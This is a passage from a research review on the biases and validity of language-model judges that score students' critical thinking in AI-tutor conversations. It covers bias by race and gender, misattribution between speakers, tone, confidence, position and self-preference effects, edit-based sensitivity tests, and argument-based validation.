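More recent experiments with student essays examine feedback instead of scores. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), Stanford researchers gave four models 600 middle school essays. According to FutureEd's *AI Essay Feedback Differs by Student Race and Gender, Study Finds*, they submitted each essay 12 more times with different descriptions of its writer. Education Week (2026) reports that the models more often told students of colour to "polish" their writing and assumed that Latino students had limited English. In one example, a model advised a student described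 as white to add specific evidence from the article.

Differences like these could affect critical thinking scores when an AI tutor leads the conversation. If the tutor asks one student for better evidence and another for smoother sentences, the second student may never get a chance to show that she can find better evidence. A judge could score both transcripts fairly and still give her a lower score.

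Results for gender vary by model. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found no significant effect of explicit gender cues on essay feedback from the DeepSeek models or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did find one for GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3 8B. Implicit cues still changed the feedback. A test that only swaps "he" for "she" in a description of the student could therefore miss some of the bias.

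A model can also disadvantage a group without identifying its members. The Hechinger Report describes an ETS study in which GPT-4o scored argumentative essays from 1 to 6. Relative to expert raters, it took more points from Asian American students than from others, although neither the model nor the raters had information about the students' race. Central tendency could produce such a gap if a group has many high scorers. In the invented class, the stronger half lost 3.6 marks on average, so any group with most of its students in that half would lose marks too. Correcting the central tendency might reduce the gap, but hiding students' names wouldn't.

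Human teachers also respond to a student's background, though not always in the same direction. Mei Tan, who led the Stanford study, told The Hechinger Report that the models are "picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". Teachers sometimes soften their criticism of students from certain groups to avoid seeming unfair or discouraging. *Discrimination in Grading?* (Bredtmann, Otten and Vonnahme, 2026) found that German pupils from ethnic minorities trailed other pupils by less in their teachers' ratings than on anonymous tests. The teachers may have been lenient, or may have credited effort and progress that a test doesn't measure.

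Comparing the sizes of human and model biases would require people and models to grade the same work under the same randomly assigned names. *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026) registers a trial that randomly assigns names to identical scripts to study bias in teachers' grades and how AI tools affect it. The trial was due to end in July 2026 and has no published results yet.

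## Biases found when models judge conversations

A model judging a conversation can credit a learner with the tutor's reasoning, because the speakers respond to each other. Its scores can also vary with whether the learner sounds friendly, annoyed or confident, and can be higher for text that resembles the model's own output.

Researchers have mostly tested for these errors in other kinds of scoring. The table lists what the judges scored in the closest studies. None of these studies had judges score a learner's critical thinking.

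| Possible error | What the judges were scoring |
|---|---|
| Crediting or blaming the wrong speaker | An AI tutor's teaching, and factual errors by AI agents |
| Reacting to emotional tone | Chatbots' replies, and pairs of answers to maths and science questions |
| Preferring confident speakers | Answers in job interviews |
| Preferring conclusions the judge shares | Arguments by AI debaters (indirect evidence only) |
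| Preferring its own writing | Feedback from AI coaches, and chatbots' replies |
| Preferring the text in one position | Pairs of chatbot answers or summaries |

The sizes of these effects may be quite different for critical thinking scores, but most of the likely causes would be present there too.

### Crediting and blaming the wrong speaker

*EduFair-Bench* (2026), the closest test on tutoring chats, compares a judge's labels with human labels. In one chemistry conversation, the tutor's last message asked a probing question and then answered it. Human labelers gave the tutor no credit for supporting the student's thinking or for leaving the student something to do, but the judge gave credit for both. This is only one conversation, and the labels describe the tutor. But a judge that overlooks who answered a question could also credit the student with the answer. Challen and Zilles's evaluator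 made a related mistake when it gave students too much credit for points they were prompted to make.

People can also find it hard to tell from a transcript who did the thinking. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), two evaluators read two students' logs of working with a language model and rated how much each student had relied on it. After using a tool that shows which goals the student worked on and which ones the AI mainly solved, they changed three of their four ratings, although one evaluator kept both students' original grades. Four cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that human scores based on raw transcripts are a doubtful standard for judging who did the thinking.

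A judge can also count a claim against a speaker who only reported it. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, documents this in teams of three AI agents planning a trip. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. In some trials the agents worked without exchanging messages, and in others each agent read everything the other two wrote. A judge, GPT-4o mini, checked their messages against six facts and counted any statement that conflicted with one as an error. The error rate it measured rose from 29% to 55% when the agents could read one another's messages, which looked as if the wrong destination had spread through the team.

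Most of the messages behind this rise correctly reported a conflict. For example, an agent might point out that the booking is for Lisbon although the travellers want to go to Barcelona, and so mention the wrong city without accepting it. Rodrigues had three other models relabel each fact, separating wrong values that an agent asserted as its own from those it attributed to someone else.

| Share of facts given a wrong value | No messages exchanged | All messages shared |
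|---|---|---|
| Asserted as the agent's own | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% |
| Total | 27.3% | 47.3% |

Nearly all of the increase is in the second row. When the agents shared messages, the booking agent's two teammates produced 50 of the scored messages. They attributed the wrong destination to another source in 49 of these and never asserted it themselves. Rodrigues withdrew an earlier claim that sharing messages had contaminated the team.

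The original 26-point increase in asserted errors with sharing came mostly from asking the judge the wrong question. It is still unclear whether sharing has a small effect. In new trials in November 2026, the rate of asserted errors was 5 percentage points lower with sharing when two judges had to agree on the label, and 1.6 points higher when either judge's label was enough. No human has checked the labels yet.

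The same mistake would be especially unfair in a critical thinking score, because challenging a claim usually means repeating it. If a student writes that "the company says nine in ten people slept better, but it ran the survey itself", a judge that looks for unsupported claims might mark her down for repeating the nine-in-ten figure, while a student who never mentioned the survey would lose nothing. Rodrigues similarly notes that the original score would favour AI agents that hide their disagreements.

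A better prompt would have the judge label each claim as the student's own, the tutor's, or reported by the student from another source. Rodrigues's labelling prompt also calls for a short quotation as evidence for each wrong value, so a person can check the attribution. Like the original prompt, it needs only one request per message.

### Errors that differ between groups

Attribution errors can be more harmful when someone compares two groups than when a teacher reads a single score. In a hypothetical study, 200 students talk to a tutor that mostly asks questions, and another 200 talk to one that mostly explains. In each group, 30% think of a rival explanation for some evidence without help.

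In the first case, the judge would get a random 10% of students wrong, missing some rival explanations and reporting others that students never gave. If the true rate were 30% in both groups, the judge would report about 34% for each and correctly show no difference. If the true rates were 30% and 50%, it would report about 34% and 50%. The difference would shrink from 20 points to 16, but the tutor with the higher true rate would still score higher.

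Suppose that the judge's only mistake is to credit students with the tutor's ideas. It does this for 5% of the remaining students who had the questioning tutor and 40% of those who had the explaining tutor, because the explaining tutor supplies many more ideas. The judge reports rates of 33.5% and 58%, so the explaining tutor seems far better even though the students in both groups reasoned equally well.

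A larger sample reduces the uncertainty that random errors add to a comparison. But when the tutor affects how often the judge makes a mistake, the error becomes part of the tutor's apparent effect, and a larger sample only makes the false result look more certain. Rodrigues's agents are a real example, because sharing messages gave them more wrong claims to report. Human scores from both groups can help correct the comparison if the human raters don't make the same mistake.

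### Tone is easier to score than substance

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in conversations with simulated users who became angrier and made excuses for bad behaviour. GPT-4o scored the chatbots from 1 to 10 on four criteria, and three trained raters scored 70 of the conversations using the same rubric.

The last column of the table shows each correlation after correcting for noise in the human scores with the ceiling formula. The corrected values are rough estimates because these are rank correlations.

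| Criterion | Reliability of the raters' average | Correlation with the judge | Corrected for rater noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Respectful tone | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Specificity and engagement | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Ethical guidance | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

The judge agreed with human raters most on empathy and respectful tone. It agreed least on ethical guidance, which required it to notice an ethical risk and decide whether the chatbot had handled it well. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because they were slightly more reliable on ethical guidance than on respectful tone, although Deng and colleagues advise caution with ethical judgments and say that people agree less about them. The exact order of the criteria is uncertain with only 70 conversations, but Pauzi and colleagues' judge also matched people better on a tutor's tone than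 on whether the tutor recognised a mistake.

Scoring an argument is probably more like scoring ethical guidance than scoring empathy, because the judge has to decide whether what someone said was right for the situation. A judge's scores could therefore correlate well with human raters' scores overall even if it scores reasoning poorly. If a discussion rubric has one row for responding respectfully to other views and another for finding flaws in them, most of the agreement could come from the first row. Researchers should report agreement for each row. The gap might be smaller with a judge newer than GPT-4o.

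Tone can also change which of two answers a judge prefers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) gave judges pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, with one answer clearer and more coherent than the other. A language model had rewritten one answer in each pair to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Five judges from 2026 reacted to tone at least as much as two judges from 2024 did. Across the tests that changed an answer's tone or added extra text, the newer judges' accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%.

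The rewriting may have made some answers less clear, so the judges may have been partly right to change their verdicts. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others changed hardly any. These differences between rewrites explained 90% of the variation in whether verdicts changed. Lukassen and colleagues say that people would need to judge the same answers to separate the effect of tone from the effect of clarity. The distinction matters for scoring students, who write things like "ugh fine" and "this is so dumb" in chats, but the study did not measure how many marks they would lose.

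### Confident speakers

Language models can give a lower score to an answer just because it sounds less certain. In Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, seven models scored answers to job interview questions. Each of the 100 questions had two answers with the same content, one of which used phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". Every model preferred the confident answers. On a five-point rubric, they averaged 3.28 and the hedged answers averaged 2.61, which is 20% lower. (The abstract says 25.6% lower, but that is roughly how much higher the confident average was than the hedged one.)

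The models' explanations didn't make the cause obvious. In a sample of final hiring decisions, the explanations listed a lack of detail as a weakness for 60 of the 66 candidates who gave hedged answers and 53 of the 66 who gave confident ones. A teacher who read that a student's answer "lacked detail" would have no reason to suspect that the model was reacting to the words "I think".

In critical thinking, the right amount of confidence depends on the evidence, whereas an employer may have some reason to want confident staff. The student who wrote that the sleep supplement might work, but that she wouldn't pay for it yet, was right to hedge because the evidence was weak. Under Pasquinelli and colleagues' definition, matching confidence to evidence is half of the skill. A judge that rewards confidence would give her a lower score than the student who was certain that nine in ten people can't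 be wrong. Telling the judge to ignore hedging would also be a mistake, because a student who says that smoking "might possibly" be harmful is hedging a claim that has very strong evidence.

Penalties for hedging could also affect some groups more than others. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. Such a small difference would probably cause only a small gap in average scores, but individual students who hedge a lot could lose many more points.

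How the judge is prompted may matter as much as which model is used. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far the verdicts moved toward it. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with the ordinary prompt, at most 2 with one alternative prompting method, and 8 to 14 with another. Changing the prompt can therefore reduce the bias toward confident answers, but asking for more elaborate reasoning may increase it if the judge uses that reasoning to justify its first impression.

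A plausible explanation can sway a model judge even when the speaker doesn't sound confident or try to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges on questions about images, changing only the explanation that came with each answer. In these image tasks, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. Learners often give plausible explanations for wrong conclusions, many of them in good faith, so a judge of critical thinking has to check whether the explanation supports the conclusion.

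Citing an authority can raise or lower a score. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reviews studies in which appeals to authority raised scores, even when the prompt warned the judge about them. But Lukassen and colleagues (2026) found that adding an invented citation to the better answer tended to shift their judges' preference away from it. Some of the citations were implausible, so the shift may have been justified. A student who names a real source might get a different result.

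### Agreement with the judge's opinion

No study seems to have directly tested whether a model judge gives higher critical thinking scores to arguments that match its own leanings. For example, a judge that tends to oppose school uniforms might score a student who argues against them higher than one who argues equally well for them.

The closest evidence is weak, but it suggests the opposite, that a model judge may prefer arguments it disagrees with. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), models argued both for and against their own prior beliefs, and another model compared the arguments. The judge rated arguments against the debaters' beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. These ratings support that conclusion only if the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, which is plausible because language models often learn from similar text.

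However, the comparison used the debaters' beliefs, not the judge's. The arguments also differed. A model may give more evidence when it argues for something it doesn't believe, and a good judge should reward that. A better test would record the judge's opinion on each question and then have it score equally strong arguments for both sides.

When a question has a correct answer, a judge has good reason to lower a student's accuracy score for a false claim. But a student can reason well from false information, for example when the tutor has given her the wrong figures. The judge might lower her reasoning score as well because her conclusion is wrong. The rubric should specify whether the judge is scoring the conclusion or how the student reasoned from the evidence she had.

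Other people's opinions are easier to keep out of the score. When Lukassen and colleagues told judges that up to 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers, it hardly affected the five judges from 2026. But *Grounded but Not Immune* cites studies in which judges moved toward a score they had been shown, or confirmed a hypothesis in the prompt. A teacher who asks a judge for a second opinion should therefore leave out her own grade and her expectations of the student.

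### When one model family tutors and judges

Language models used as judges sometimes score their own writing too highly, which researchers call self-preference. The proposed explanation is that they give higher scores to familiar text, meaning text whose next words they can easily predict, and a model's own writing is usually highly predictable to it. DeShong and colleagues cite research that links the bias to the familiarity of the text and not just to the model family that wrote it. A judge could therefore also favour a student who writes in a similar style or who used AI to polish her messages.

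Self-preference could also come from a lack of skill rather than familiarity. A model that is poor at research planning will write a weak plan and then fail to recognise a better one. To separate the two explanations, researchers could test whether the model also prefers equally weak plans by other models over better ones. Either way, a school that uses a judge unable to recognise better reasoning than its own will underrate its best students.

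Two 2026 studies of conversational AI found no clear self-preference. DeShong and colleagues compared two AI coaches for dental hygiene students, one built on a Qwen model and the other on a Granite model. They tested whether Qwen and Granite judges favoured the coach from their own family more than a neutral judge did, and found no case that met their criterion. The Qwen judge viewed the Qwen coach's correctness less favourably than the neutral judge did.

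This is a weak test of familiarity because both coaches learned to write feedback from examples by Claude, so their writing may not have closely resembled Qwen's or Granite's. DeShong and colleagues also checked whether a Claude judge became more generous as the coaches trained on more of Claude's examples, and found no pattern that held for both coaches.

In Deng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the chatbots being judged. It gave its own conversations the highest average score, but comparison with human ratings showed no sign that it scored them unusually high. GPT-4o also came first when Gemini 2.5 judged the same conversations, and its lead was about half a point with either judge.

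Self-preference is most likely to matter when developers compare AI tutors and the judge belongs to the same model family as one of them. It matters less when the judge scores only what the learner wrote. But learners can repeat the tutor's phrases. A student who does so will sound more like the tutor, and a judge from the tutor's model family might score her higher for that. This effect is untested, but it would add to the problem of giving students credit for the tutor's ideas. MASA and Google's Vantage both use one model family to run the conversation and to score it. Rescoring a sample with a judge from another family would be an easy check.

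People who rate AI tutors show a related bias. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, some of the 162 participants read that their chatbot was a more advanced model than it was, and others read that it was less advanced. The first group rated it more highly before using it. After three tasks, the gap between the groups' impressions had narrowed but not closed, though what they had read did not affect the quality of their work. When human ratings serve as the standard for a judge, the raters shouldn't know which model they are rating.

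### The order of the texts

A judge comparing two conversations may favour the one it reads first or the one it reads second. This position bias was one of the first faults researchers found in model judges, and it has become much smaller in some of them. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they just repeated the question. The increase was 37 and 21 verdicts out of 100 for the two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for the five from 2026.

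Other tests show larger biases in some recent models. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 21 judges compare chatbot answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from that rate by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time they repeated the test, so checking their reliability alone would not have revealed their strong bias.

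The bias also depends on the task. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points away from half when it judged chatbot answers. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries, and its verdict depended on their order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those cases and whichever came first in only one. A developer therefore can't rely on a result from chatbot answers when choosing a judge to compare students' conversations.

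Position bias can create a false improvement. Suppose a teacher asks a judge which of two chats shows better reasoning, and always puts the student's September chat before her June chat. If the judge chooses the second chat 58% of the time when the two are equally well reasoned, 58% of an unchanged class will appear to have improved and 42% to have got worse. The teacher can avoid this by asking in both orders and counting the pair as a tie when the verdict changes.

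Scoring one conversation at a time removes this kind of position bias, which is why DeShong and colleagues chose it. But a judge may still favour a score level because of its position in the rubric, or score a criterion differently depending on which criteria come before it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies both effects in six open models. One of its methods rotates the score levels so that each appears equally often in every position, and uses all the resulting scores. This takes ten readings of each conversation for a five-level rubric. A teacher who can't run that many can at least keep the rubric in the same order for every student.

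## Whether the score changes when the reasoning changes

Most tests for bias change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two answers or the spelling, and check whether the score stays the same. A judge that gave every conversation the same score would pass all of them. To find out whether a score measures reasoning, researchers also have to change the reasoning and see whether the score changes.

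Agreement with human raters can't replace this test. Length and good reasoning often go together in real conversations, so the word counter described earlier could match its raters. An edit can change the reasoning while keeping the length the same, or change the length while keeping the reasoning the same.

### Invariance and construct sensitivity

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two numbers to describe a judge. Invariance (S) is the chance that the verdict stays the same when an edit preserves the construct, and construct sensitivity (R) is the chance that the verdict changes when an edit changes the construct.

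S = Pr(same verdict after an edit that preserves the construct)

R = Pr(different verdict after an edit that changes the construct)

A judge that gives every text the same score has S = 1 and R = 0. One that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1, and one that passes or fails each text by coin toss has 0.5 for both. None of these judges responds to reasoning, but S and R average 0.5 for all three, so reporting only a combined number would hide the problem. R also can't be interpreted by itself. To show that a judge responds to reasoning, R has to be well above 1 − S, which is how often the judge changes its verdict after a harmless edit.

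Chen and colleagues prove that S and R don't limit each other, since one can construct a judge with any combination of the two. Making a judge ignore spelling, tone and order may raise S to 1, but R could still have any value.

Whether an edit should change the score depends on the rubric. Correcting a student's spelling shouldn't affect her score for evidence, but it could fairly raise a score for clarity, which is one of Paul and Elder's standards. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the score should change, because changing "some" to "all" can ruin an argument and a complete rewrite can leave the reasoning as it was.

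### Comparing judges at the same invariance

S and R both depend on how much the score must change to count as a new verdict. Suppose two judges score conversations from 0 to 100.

| Judge and cut-off | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, counting any change of 1 point or more | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Judge A, counting only changes of 10 points or more | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Judge B, counting only changes of 10 points or more | 0.95 | 0.60 |

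Comparisons between judges should use the same S. When both judges have an S of 0.95, Judge B detects far more of the changes that matter. Judge A looks more sensitive when the first and last rows are compared, but its 0.80 comes with score changes on half of the harmless edits.

Changing the prompt can have the same effect as changing the cut-off. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with those of experts. With the standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B caught only 5.4% of the proposals that the experts considered unsound and passed all of the sound ones. With a harsher prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but passed only 74.4% of the sound ones. A judge could produce both results just by becoming stricter, without getting any better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

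### Four edits to one message

This invented example shows how an edit test could work in a conversation. A student and an AI tutor are discussing whether the student's school should ban phones at lunch. The student writes: "i still say ban them. the school near us did it and in their survey less kids said they sat alone. ppl say u need ur phone for emergencies but the office can call ur parents".

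The rubric has two rows. For evidence, a student gets 1 for giving none, 2 for giving relevant evidence, and 3 for also considering how strong it is. For objections, a student gets 1 for mentioning none, 2 for mentioning one, and 3 for also answering it. The table shows the scores that a valid judge should give.

| Edit | What happens to the message | Evidence | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2 | 3 |
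| Polish it | Standard spelling and grammar, same points | 2 | 3 |
| Lengthen it | Twice as many words, same points | 2 | 3 |
| Remove its evidence | He no longer mentions the survey | 1 | 3 |
| Remove its answer to the objection | He no longer mentions the office | 2 | 2 |

Each removal should lower the score on one row and not change the other. If removing the survey also lowers the score for objections, the judge shows a halo effect, which a total score would not reveal.

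Removing the survey also makes the message shorter, so a judge that rewards length would lower its score and seem sensitive to evidence. A fairer edit would replace the survey with an irrelevant remark of about the same length, such as one about the school's new gym. The judge should lower the evidence score as much as it did when the survey was removed. Scoring the original message several times first also helps, because some judges change their scores even when the text stays the same.

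Lengthening a text without changing its reasoning is hard. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad scientific sentences, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a new claim about the evidence. Three rewrites of the prompt didn't stop this, so the researchers filtered out such phrases automatically. Their human annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. The researchers dropped both lengthening edits, so their figure for S doesn't show that length doesn't affect judges' scores.

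Conversations add problems that single sentences don't have. If the tester deletes the student's mention of the survey but the tutor's next message praises him for it, the judge can still learn about the survey. The tester has to edit the tutor's reply as well, or end the transcript before it. If the student mentions the survey again later, his score for the whole conversation perhaps shouldn't change.

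### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A model rewrote well-supported sentences to claim too much. Some edits extended a claim to more cases, for example by changing "some" to "all". Others made a claim more definite without extending it, for example by deleting "may". Control edits changed only formatting, clause order or formality.

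Three annotators checked whether each edit changed the claim. They saw all 478 pairs of sentences with the evidence, without knowing which sentence had been edited, and chose the one that claimed more than the evidence supported, if either did. Any two annotators agreed about 85% of the time. An edit stayed in the study only if most annotators saw the intended effect, which left 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 controls.

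An earlier version of the study used a model instead of human annotators to confirm that the edits had made the claims too strong. The model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more definite, each time identifying the change in wording but classifying it as unimportant. If the researchers had accepted these rejections, they would have tested judges only on edits that a model could already recognize as making a claim too strong.

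The researchers asked seven judges for grades and, for each judge, chose the cut-off that gave the highest R while keeping S at 0.90 or above. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, meaning that the judges changed their verdicts after about 5% of the harmless edits and 32% of the edits that made a claim too strong. The judges therefore responded to the claims to some extent, but missed about two-thirds of the overstated ones.

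The matching was only approximate because some judges used few distinct grades, which left few cut-offs to choose from. Even so, the judges differed a lot. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an R of 0.561 and an S of 0.917, while Llama 4 Scout had an R of 0.093 and an S of 0.979. Claude Haiku repeated its grade for the same sentence only 41% of the time, compared with 97% for Llama. A school that chose between the two on repeatability would have picked Llama, which missed about nine in ten changes.

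The judges detected claims that covered more cases (R = 0.383) better than claims that were more definite (R = 0.262). The difference was 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). It was in the same direction for all seven judges, although for one it was only 0.003. The next table gives R for each kind of edit, with invented examples.

| Edit | Example | Type | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | "some pupils" becomes "most pupils" | More cases | 0.445 |
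| Extend to a new area | "reading" becomes "reading and maths" | More cases | 0.445 |
| Remove a condition | "in small groups" disappears | More definite | 0.379 |
| Turn one result into a rule | "improved" becomes "improves" | More cases | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | "ten-year-olds" becomes "children" | More cases | 0.299 |
| Add an intensifier | "improved" becomes "markedly improved" | More definite | 0.235 |
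| Remove a hedge | "may improve" becomes "improves" | More definite | 0.210 |

The division into two types is debatable. Dropping the condition from "the teaching method worked in small groups" extends the claim to large classes, so this edit could also count as adding cases. Counting it that way would widen the gap to about 0.16. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another grouping fits their results slightly better. The safest conclusion is that these judges were worst at noticing missing hedges and added intensifiers.

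Changes in sentence length probably don't explain the gap, because both types of edit typically changed a sentence's length by about 5%. The gap was slightly larger on the sentences where all three annotators agreed.

Most of the seven judges are small, cheap models, so the strongest current models may notice more. The study covered four domains but gives no separate results for them. Chen and colleagues also predict that taking a majority vote or combining judges would raise S without raising R, but they haven't tested this. They state in their abstract that asking a model to be accurate makes it claim fewer cases but sound more definite, yet in the paper they list this as a prediction they haven't measured.

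### From scientific sentences to conversations

Overstating the evidence is only one fault in reasoning, but Pasquinelli and colleagues' definition makes it a central one. The student who wrote that the sleep supplement "might work" would reason worse if she wrote that it works. A judge that does not detect deleted hedges could give both versions the same score.

A judge could also give the overconfident version a higher score, since the models Kharchenko and colleagues tested favored confident answers. Chen and colleagues' R counts any change of verdict, so a judge that gave overconfidence higher scores would appear sensitive. When testing a critical thinking score, researchers should count only changes in the right direction.

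Applying the 0.319 to conversations assumes that judges handle a chat much as they handle a single sentence with its evidence beside it. In a chat, the evidence may be ten messages earlier or come from the tutor, which could make changes harder to detect. But a student may also repeat a claim several times, which gives the judge more chances to detect that it goes beyond the evidence.

An edit test also assumes that people can agree on which version shows better reasoning. The annotators agreed well about scientific claims, but hedges are less clear in conversation. "I think" may express doubt about the evidence, or it may just be polite. For other parts of critical thinking, such as weighing an objection seriously, human raters might disagree too often for the test to work. Removing a whole piece of evidence or an answer to an objection is a larger change than deleting "may", so judges might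 notice it more often, but we can't estimate how often from the results on scientific sentences.

### Explanations that hide a mistake

Edit tests should include bad arguments as well as good ones. If someone polishes the wording of a wrong explanation, its reasoning score should stay low, but the mistake may be harder to see.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in answers written by models, testing whether reading the explanation for an answer helps people tell whether the answer is right. Nineteen undergraduates checked maths answers and were right 80.9% of the time when they saw explanations and 83.6% of the time when they didn't. That difference is too small to show that the explanations did harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

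The researchers then used models as raters to compare versions of the same chatbot at different stages of training. On school arithmetic problems, the raters accepted some wrong answers when they saw only the answer. When they also read the explanation, they caught 71.7% of these errors in one version of Tulu 3.1 8B, but only 60.2% after the developers had trained it further on people's preferences. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra training made all the explanations more fluent, including the wrong ones.

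Restyling the explanations didn't make errors easier to catch either, but it helped to add information, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

This is indirect evidence about students, but students can also use AI to polish their messages. A judge that relies on how an explanation sounds would then have less evidence for its score. Giving the judge the source the student is discussing is more likely to help than telling it to read more carefully.

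### Labels that surface form can predict

Chen and colleagues report that, in several popular test sets, a program that doesn't understand the answers can match many of the human or official labels. If many judges miss changes in reasoning, this could explain why agreement studies haven't exposed them.

Simple programs were trained to predict which of two answers to the same question was labeled as preferred, using features such as length, punctuation, the number of hedges and short strings of letters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

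| Test set | Source of the labels | Labels matched by surface form |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Votes by people | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pairs were built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pairs were built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pairs were built | 54.7% |

The abstract gives the range of 55% to 67% for five datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers and no pairs. The strings of letters also gave the programs a little information about the answers' content.

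These results make high agreement less impressive. GPT-4's agreement of about 80% on MT-Bench is only about 13 points higher than that of a program that looks at surface form. GPT-4 may still have read the answers carefully, but the agreement figure can't show that it did, because a judge could reach much of that agreement from surface form alone.

Chen and colleagues call the gap between human agreement and the best surface program's agreement "validation power". If people agree with the labels 80% of the time and a surface program matches 78%, even an excellent judge's agreement with the labels is little evidence that it understands the answers. Researchers who compare a judge with human scores for critical thinking could also report how often a surface program matches those scores. On Peczuh and colleagues' essays, for example, GPT-5 barely beat a grader that always gave the most common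 label.

Controlling for one surface feature can create another clue to the right answer. RewardBench was designed to stop models from getting credit for choosing long answers, but its shorter answer is correct 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench works better because it presents every answer in three styles, so style reveals less about which answer is right.

The problem can be extreme when a model writes the texts and each text is labeled according to the instructions the model received. In one such set of scientific claims, surface form alone was enough to match 99.6% of the labels. Tests of Vantage and MASA that use simulated learners carry a similar risk. If a model writes shorter messages when told to play a weak student, a judge can recover the intended skill level from their length. Editing messages from real students, with people checking the edits, avoids this.

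### Judging research proposals

Models also have trouble matching experts on whole arguments. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

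Models had to pick the proposal the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points in either direction. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

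The 77% is an estimate because, for many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where someone had, agreement was 83%, but the test's creators had selected these pairs for being clear. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly more than by chance. Much of their disagreement arose because they expected different techniques to work or weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A single expert's opinion would therefore be a poor standard for testing a judge on an ordinary pair.

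Some of the models' mistakes came from using the wrong criterion. The rubric said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but on pairs written for the same question, the models' explanations still relied on this 42% of the time. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs. A model judging critical thinking could similarly reward a student for answering the tutor's question directly when the rubric is about how well she supported her answer.

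A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor the models had enough time or resources. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. More time might have changed both the experts' preferences and the models' choices.

Models do better on a related task where the score depends on whether their own experiments succeed. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. They had to design experiments and use the results to decide what to try next, while a separate model wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with less than half the computing time. TASTE instead tests whether a model prefers the same proposals as an expert. Scoring critical thinking in a conversation is closer to TASTE, because nobody can run an experiment to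 find out whether a student weighed an objection well.

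## What evidence each use of the scores requires

Whether a judge is good enough depends on how its scores will be used. A judge that misses most overstated claims may be adequate for starting a class discussion, but even one that ranks students well may be unfit to decide whether a student fails. Kane (1990) built a method on this idea in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, arguing that researchers validate an interpretation of a score, including any decision that follows from it, and not the test itself.

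*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) illustrates the point with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. The test's results are highly repeatable and strongly associated with the disease. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because PSA is often high in men without cancer and the test leads to unnecessary biopsies. It is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

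### From transcript to decision

Kane's later work, including *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), divides the reasoning from a performance to a decision into four inferences. Here is how they apply to Maya, the invented student who discussed school start times with an AI tutor.

| Inference | Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Maya's messages deserve a 3 for evaluating evidence | The judge credited her with the tutor's idea |
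| Generalisation | She would get about a 3 on other topics and from other judges | She knows a lot about schools and little about medicine |
| Extrapolation | She also questions evidence outside the assessment | Nobody prompts her when she reads an advert at home |
| Decision | She should move on to harder material | She would learn more by practising on unprompted examples |

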